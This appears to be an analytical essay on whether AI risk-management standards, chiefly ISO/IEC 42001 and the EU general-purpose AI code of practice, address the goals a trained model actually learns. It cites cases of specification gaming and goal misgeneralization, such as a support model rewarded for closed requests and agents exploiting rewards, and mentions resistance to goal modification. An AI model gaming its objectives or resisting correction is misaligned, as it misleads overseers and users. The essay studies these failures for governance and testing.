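Before it wrote the framework, NIST mentioned the need to ensure "the alignment of ever more powerful advanced AI systems" in a 2021 concept paper. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) quote this passage in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*. They wrote their paper at the University of California, Berkeley, to give NIST guidance on catastrophic risks that the agency might not have the resources to write itself.

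They offered no guidance on alignment for the framework's first version. They put "Objectives Specification", which they explain as the alignment of a system's behaviour with its designers' goals, in a chapter of ideas for later. For the first version, they recommended only guidance that was clear, drew on practices people could cite, and could at least be documented so that somebody, such as an auditor, could check it from the records. Guidance on characterizing and measuring a system's alignment would have had difficulty meeting that standard in 2022.

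By January 2025 several of the same people had found a way to include the subject. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) adapt NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 23894 for developers of large general-purpose models. One of their high-priority steps is to track important risks "even if they cannot yet be measured", such as "objectives mis-specification". They regard the high-priority steps as the minimum that users of the profile should take.

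This partly answers the worry that organizations asked to record learned goals would record confident guesses, because a developer can record the risk instead without claiming to know the model's goal. For the hospital's model, the developer might write that raters liked summaries that looked thorough, that the model may have learned to produce such summaries even when this makes them less accurate, and that doctors' corrections over the next six months should give some indication of whether it has.

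A misspecified objective is a fault in what people asked for, so the term covers the boat-racing agent in CoastRunners but not the CoinRun agent, whose reward was correct. Other parts of the 2025 profile depend less on what caused the behaviour. The profile recommends red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour, to find "emergent properties" as well as dangerous capabilities. It also lists loss of understanding and control of a system among the factors that could lead to severe harm. A red team that moved the coin would discover the agent's tendency to head for the right-hand side without having to know what caused it.

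### Misalignment in the EU code of practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, and since July 2025 developers have been able to use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code's safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models, which pose what the Act calls systemic risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) summarizes the sources of risk that the code distinguishes: a model's capabilities, its propensities, its affordances (roughly, what its tools and set-up enable it to do) and other sources, including the context of use.

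A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, which is close to what this reference calls a learned goal. The code's list of propensities includes misalignment with human intent, misalignment with human values, and harmful resistance to having goals modified. Providers also have to assess the risk of losing control of a model, which the code connects with misalignment.

The code therefore comes closer to addressing the learned goal than the other official documents discussed here. The Commission's guidelines acknowledge that implicit objectives exist, while a developer following the code has to consider whether its model's tendencies depart from what people intended. The draft amendment to ISO/IEC 22989 applies "alignment" to use and outcomes, whereas the code applies "misalignment" to the model itself. But this chapter applies to few organizations. The bank's credit model and the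 hospital's X-ray classifier, for example, are far too narrow to pose systemic risk.

The code also covers management in Commitment 8, which deals with who at a provider is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this commitment in detail. The provider must allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It must describe the allocation in its safety framework and give the people responsible adequate resources, including computing power and access to information. If researchers at the company suspected that a model had learned to produce whatever its grader scores highly, somebody would already be responsible for that risk.

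Clause 6.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 also makes people responsible, but for achieving objectives that the organization chose. A head of customer service who has met a target for resolved requests has fulfilled her responsibility under that clause. A risk owner under Commitment 8 can't fulfill theirs in the same way by meeting a target, because they are responsible for the risk from the model itself.

### Two levels of objectives in frontier risk management

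Ziosi and colleagues separate organizational and system objectives more explicitly than any of these frameworks. Their April 2026 survey lists what remains unresolved at each stage of risk management for the most capable AI systems, and its section on setting objectives treats the organization's objectives and the AI system's objectives under separate headings. They consider that ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 mainly address narrower systems.

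An organizational objective is what risk management should achieve, such as legal compliance, a social benefit or profit. The paper cites Annex C of ISO/IEC 42001 for a list of such objectives. According to the paper, developers of general-purpose systems face a particular difficulty because their products have many uses and might lead to discoveries that change the organization's aims.

At the system level, setting objectives means specifying "desired properties and behaviours of the AI system itself". Developers write detailed specifications of how a model should behave, which guide the engineers who train it and the annotators who judge its answers. Much of the debate that Ziosi and colleagues report is about whose values these specifications should express. Some researchers propose designs that balance competing views. Others dismiss such designs as "pluralism washing" because they do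 not change the underlying inequalities of power.

This still describes what people want. Even if a specification expresses exactly the right values, training can produce a model that tends towards something else. The survey covers this possibility under other headings. It lists "mis-specified system objectives", ambiguous decision authority and poor data quality among the sources of risk, which aren't harmful in themselves but can lead to harm. It mentions propensities in the same passage and again when discussing the tests developers run on their models. Readers have to combine these passages to see that a system objective and a propensity can diverge.

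Ziosi and colleagues also sort the open problems by type. They class the difficulty of formulating good system objectives as a shortcoming in implementation, meaning that people broadly agree on what to do but fail to do it. That seems optimistic, given the dispute over values they describe. They class the difficulty of inferring real-world effects from tests as a lack of scientific consensus. Tests may give a model less computing power or fewer tools than it will have in use, and small changes to a prompt can alter the results. If this classification is right, it is harder for an organization to find out what its system has learned than to write down what the system should do.

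Timing is another open problem in the survey. Existing frameworks often recommend setting objectives early, before anyone has identified the risks, while also recommending continual revision. This directly affects learned goals, because a model's tendencies can't be known before training. The hospital could not have written "never leave out an allergy to make room for normal test results" until it had seen its model make that mistake. Clause 6.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 lets the hospital add that objective afterwards, since it requires objectives to be "updated as appropriate", but the hospital decides when an update is appropriate.

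## Should ISO/IEC 42001 name learned goals, and how could it?

ISO/IEC 42001 should name learned goals in its guidance, but it should not yet require organizations to determine them, because nobody could reliably do so for a large model. Developers can already record what they trained a model on, where the training formula falls short and which conditions never varied during training. The standard does not explicitly require any of these records.

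### The case for leaving the text alone

One argument for the present text is that the standard applies to any organization, "regardless of size, type and nature", and its introduction states that it avoids specific guidance on management processes. A tax office that runs a rule-based program has no training objective, and a dental clinic that buys a chatbot to book appointments has probably never seen the objective used to train it.

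That is a good reason to keep learned goals out of the main clauses, but the guidance could still mention them. In the Bureau of Indian Standards' reproduction of the text, B.4.3 recommends documenting, "for machine learning, the categories of data", such as training and test data. The tax office can ignore that line, and it could also ignore one about training objectives.

The measurement objection is harder to answer. An audit, by definition, involves obtaining evidence and evaluating it objectively. But two competent teams could study the same large model and disagree about what it had learned, and an auditor would have no accepted method for deciding between them. Ziosi and colleagues report a lack of stable scientific consensus on managing the risks of the most capable systems, which they attribute to the pace of technological change. They do not make this argument about the standard,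 but their observation supports it. If SC 42 wrote today's tests into a requirement, organizations might have to keep running them after researchers had abandoned them.

One can also argue that learned goals belong in technical specifications, which can describe particular methods. SC 42 already divides some subjects this way. ISO/IEC 42001 mentions fairness and explainability only briefly, while separate specifications cover how to treat unwanted bias and how to explain a model's results. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), the specification on bias came out in October 2024 and the one on explainability in September 2025. Both came out after ISO/IEC 42001, so SC 42 named these subjects in the management standard before it had finished the technical documents, and it could do the same with learned goals.

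### The case for changing it

The best argument for a change is that people choose the training objective. Somebody at the internet company decided to reward its support model when a request stayed closed for seven days. Writing that down would have taken a minute and required no new research. A second sentence could have recorded the known gap that a customer may still have the problem but not write back within a week.

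The introduction to the standard also supports a change, because it states that organizations are expected to focus on features unique to AI, and that using machine learning "rather than human-coded logic" changes how people develop and justify systems. Learned goals result from that difference. If a programmer makes a mistake in a rule, people can still read the rule, but the CoinRun agent learned its tendency to run to the right, so there is no written rule to read.

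Another argument for naming learned goals is that organizations may treat the listed controls as sufficient. The standard repeatedly warns against this, stating that Annex A's controls "are not exhaustive" and that Annex B's guidance is a starting point that is not always sufficient. But the comparison with Annex A that clause 6.1.3 requires can't reveal a subject the annex omits. This argument shows that a careful organization could stop at that comparison, but not how often organizations do.

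Adding items to the lists makes them look more complete. An organization that found learned goals in Annex C might be more confident that anything still missing didn't matter. This is a reason to add few items and choose them well.

### Four possible changes

SC 42 could change the definition of "objective", the vocabulary, the design guidance or the list of risk sources.

| Change | What an organization would do differently | What an auditor could check | Objection that remains |
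|---|---|---|---|
| A note under "objective" | Use different terms for management's targets and the training formula | Very little, because the note would add no requirement | Nobody has to look at what a model has learned |
| A vocabulary entry with a domain label | Use one term in contracts, test reports and incident records | Whether people use the term consistently | A definition provides no way to measure what it defines |
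| A line in the design guidance | Record the training objective and its known gaps | Whether the record exists and how it compares with the AI objectives | Unknown gaps stay out, and buyers may lack the information |
| A risk source in Annex C | Ask what else the model could have learned | Whether the organization considered the source, and what it did next | Nobody can reliably estimate the likelihood |

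The note could read: "In machine learning, 'objective' can also mean the function that training optimizes. This document does not use the word in that sense." SC 42 has already added a similar note under "performance". The new note would prevent some confusion among engineers and managers, with almost no downside. But it would not have helped the internet company, whose staff could have kept the two senses separate and still used the seven-day test for both.

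A vocabulary entry could define a learned goal as an outcome that a trained model's behaviour tends towards, whether or not anyone specified it. Defining the goal by behaviour would avoid the dispute over whether models really have goals. The entry could carry the domain label "machine learning". SC 42 used such a label for "planning" in ISO/IEC 22989, and in ISO/IEC 42001 it added the label "risk" to the definition of "control" it took from ISO 31000, presumably because engineers also speak of controlling a machine.

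The entry might mainly benefit auditors, who have to know the terminology of ISO/IEC 22989. But it would not bind anyone, and SC 42 might have to update the dated reference in clause 2 of ISO/IEC 42001 before the entry applied to that standard.

The line in the design guidance would go into the list of design choices in B.6.2.3. For machine learning, it could list "the training objective, known ways in which a high score can differ from the intended result, and relevant conditions that did not vary in training". The last item covers cases like CoinRun, where the reward matched the intended result but the coin was always in the same place during training. An auditor could then compare this record with the procedure for measuring the AI objective.

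Organizations could still choose not to follow the line, since it would be guidance. SC 42 could instead put the training objective into control A.6.2.3 itself, which would bind every organization that selects the control. That would be reasonable for developers, but a company that fine-tunes a purchased model may be unable to find out how the supplier trained it. The control would need to let such a company record that it had asked and what it was told.

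A new entry in Annex C could state that a trained model may pursue an outcome other than its intended purpose, even if it scores well in training and testing. This would have given the energy supplier's assessor a reason to ask what else could earn a reward for getting customers to agree to repayment plans. The entry could also become boilerplate, with an organization copying "model may learn the wrong goal; likelihood low" into every risk register without examining any model. An honest assessor could leave the likelihood open, as clause 6.1.2 allows, and describe the planned tests instead.

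If SC 42 made only one of these changes, the line in the design guidance would be the best choice, because it produces a record that people can compare with others. The risk source would also help organizations that buy their models, because they can ask what a model might have learned even if they don't know its reward.

### Adding a control under the present text

An organization doesn't have to wait for SC 42. Clause 6.1.3 requires it to identify whether its risk treatment needs controls beyond Annex A, and a note allows it to design them or take them from existing sources. A developer could adopt this one:

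An illustrative requirement could read, "For each model it trains or fine-tunes, the organization shall document the training objective, known ways to score well on it without achieving the intended purpose, and relevant conditions that did not vary in training. Before release and after significant changes, someone who did not design the training objective shall run at least 20 tests in which the intended behaviour and a plausible unintended one would give different results, and record what the model did."

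For the internet company, the tester could give the model faults it can't repair. A model that aims to solve problems should admit that it can't help, while one that aims to keep requests closed should promise an update. For the version trained only on households, the written record would have included "all customers were households", so a tester could have tried a shop's router with card terminals attached.

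The number of tests matters because a tendency may show itself only some of the time. If it appears in a share p of the relevant situations, and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n tests is:

$$P=1-(1-p)^n$$

The language model that Arghal and colleagues tested on a grid picked up a useless key in 17 per cent of runs. One test would have a 17 per cent chance of revealing a tendency that strong, and 20 tests would have a 98 per cent chance. If the tendency appeared in only 2 per cent of situations, 20 tests would miss it about two times in three. The organization should therefore run more tests where a rare failure could do serious harm. More tests will not help, however, if the tester has not thought of the unintended behaviour to look for.

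An organization that decides the control is necessary must include it in the statement of applicability, align it with its AI objectives, document it and communicate it. Clause 8.1 then requires the organization to monitor whether the control is effective. Audits also cover the organization's own requirements, so auditors could record a nonconformity if the internet company adopted the control but skipped the tests.

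The auditors could check that the tests took place, that an independent person ran them, and that the two behaviours would have given different results. They could not certify that the model had learned the right goal. The standard does not require that much of a control, since a note to its definition of a control states that controls may not always have the intended effect.

However, the organizations most likely to write such a control already know about specification gaming. A change to the published guidance would reach the others.

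### When SC 42 could revise the standard

ISO reviews each international standard at least once every five years. In a review, national standards bodies vote on whether to confirm the standard, revise or amend it, or withdraw it. A committee can also start a revision earlier. ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023, so its first regular review is due by about the end of 2028. The vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, came out in July 2022, so its review is due by about mid-2027.

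If a review ends in a decision to change the text, the change can take years. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records that in April 2020 the committee approved the study justifying an AI management standard, and that in October it approved the project plan for ISO/IEC 42001. The standard was published three years and two months later. If a full revision began at the end of 2028 and took as long, it would appear in early 2032. An amendment limited to a note, a line of guidance and a risk source should be quicker.

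SC 42's programme listed no amendment to ISO/IEC 42001 in June 2026, though one could have started since. The 2025 business plan includes an "assessment of possible revision of existing body of work" in the 36-month roadmap of Working Group 1, which handles foundational standards and developed ISO/IEC 42001. The assessment covers the group's work in general, so the plan doesn't commit anyone to revising this standard, but the assessment's timing fits the review due in 2028.

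### Current projects on agents, oversight and testing

The business plan of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 names no projects about alignment, but it doesn't list all 61 projects the committee had active in September 2025. Work on agents was at an early stage. The data group planned to look at data management for agentic AI within 12 months, and the use cases group planned to identify possible projects on AI agents and human-machine teaming within 36 months. Neither item mentions an agent's goals or who sets them.

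That question may come up sooner in the work on vocabulary. *Watching the Shift* (Potter, 2025), which draws on the closing reports of the committee's October 2025 meeting, outlines the foundational group's work, including revisions to ISO/IEC 22989 and ISO/IEC 23053 and "the semantics of 'agentic AI'". Anyone defining "agentic" will have to deal with the existing definition of an AI agent, which refers to "its goals" without explaining whose they are.

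Work on human oversight is further along. SC 42 agreed in April 2023 to ballot on starting the project. The draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), reached the voting stage in November 2025. It covers "human control and monitoring of AI systems" and extends an earlier specification, ISO/IEC TS 8200. Guidance on monitoring could help with learned goals if it recommends that reviewers compare many outputs. A separate project, ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Requirements and guidance for the organizational implementation of human-machine teaming*, will set requirements for organizations where people and AI systems work together.

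Methods for detecting a wrong goal would fit best in ISO/IEC 42119, SC 42's series on testing. The business plan schedules a part within 36 months on machine-learning systems that have stopped learning, and a part in five years or more on systems that continue to learn. The news app's drifting recommender would not be covered until the later part is published.

ISO/IEC 42003, the guide to implementing ISO/IEC 42001, could reach organizations before any revision of the standard does. ISO/IEC (2025) registered the project in March 2025, and its scope includes the competencies of people who work on AI management systems. The guide can't add requirements to ISO/IEC 42001, but it could include a sample control on training objectives and recommend that these people know what a reward is.
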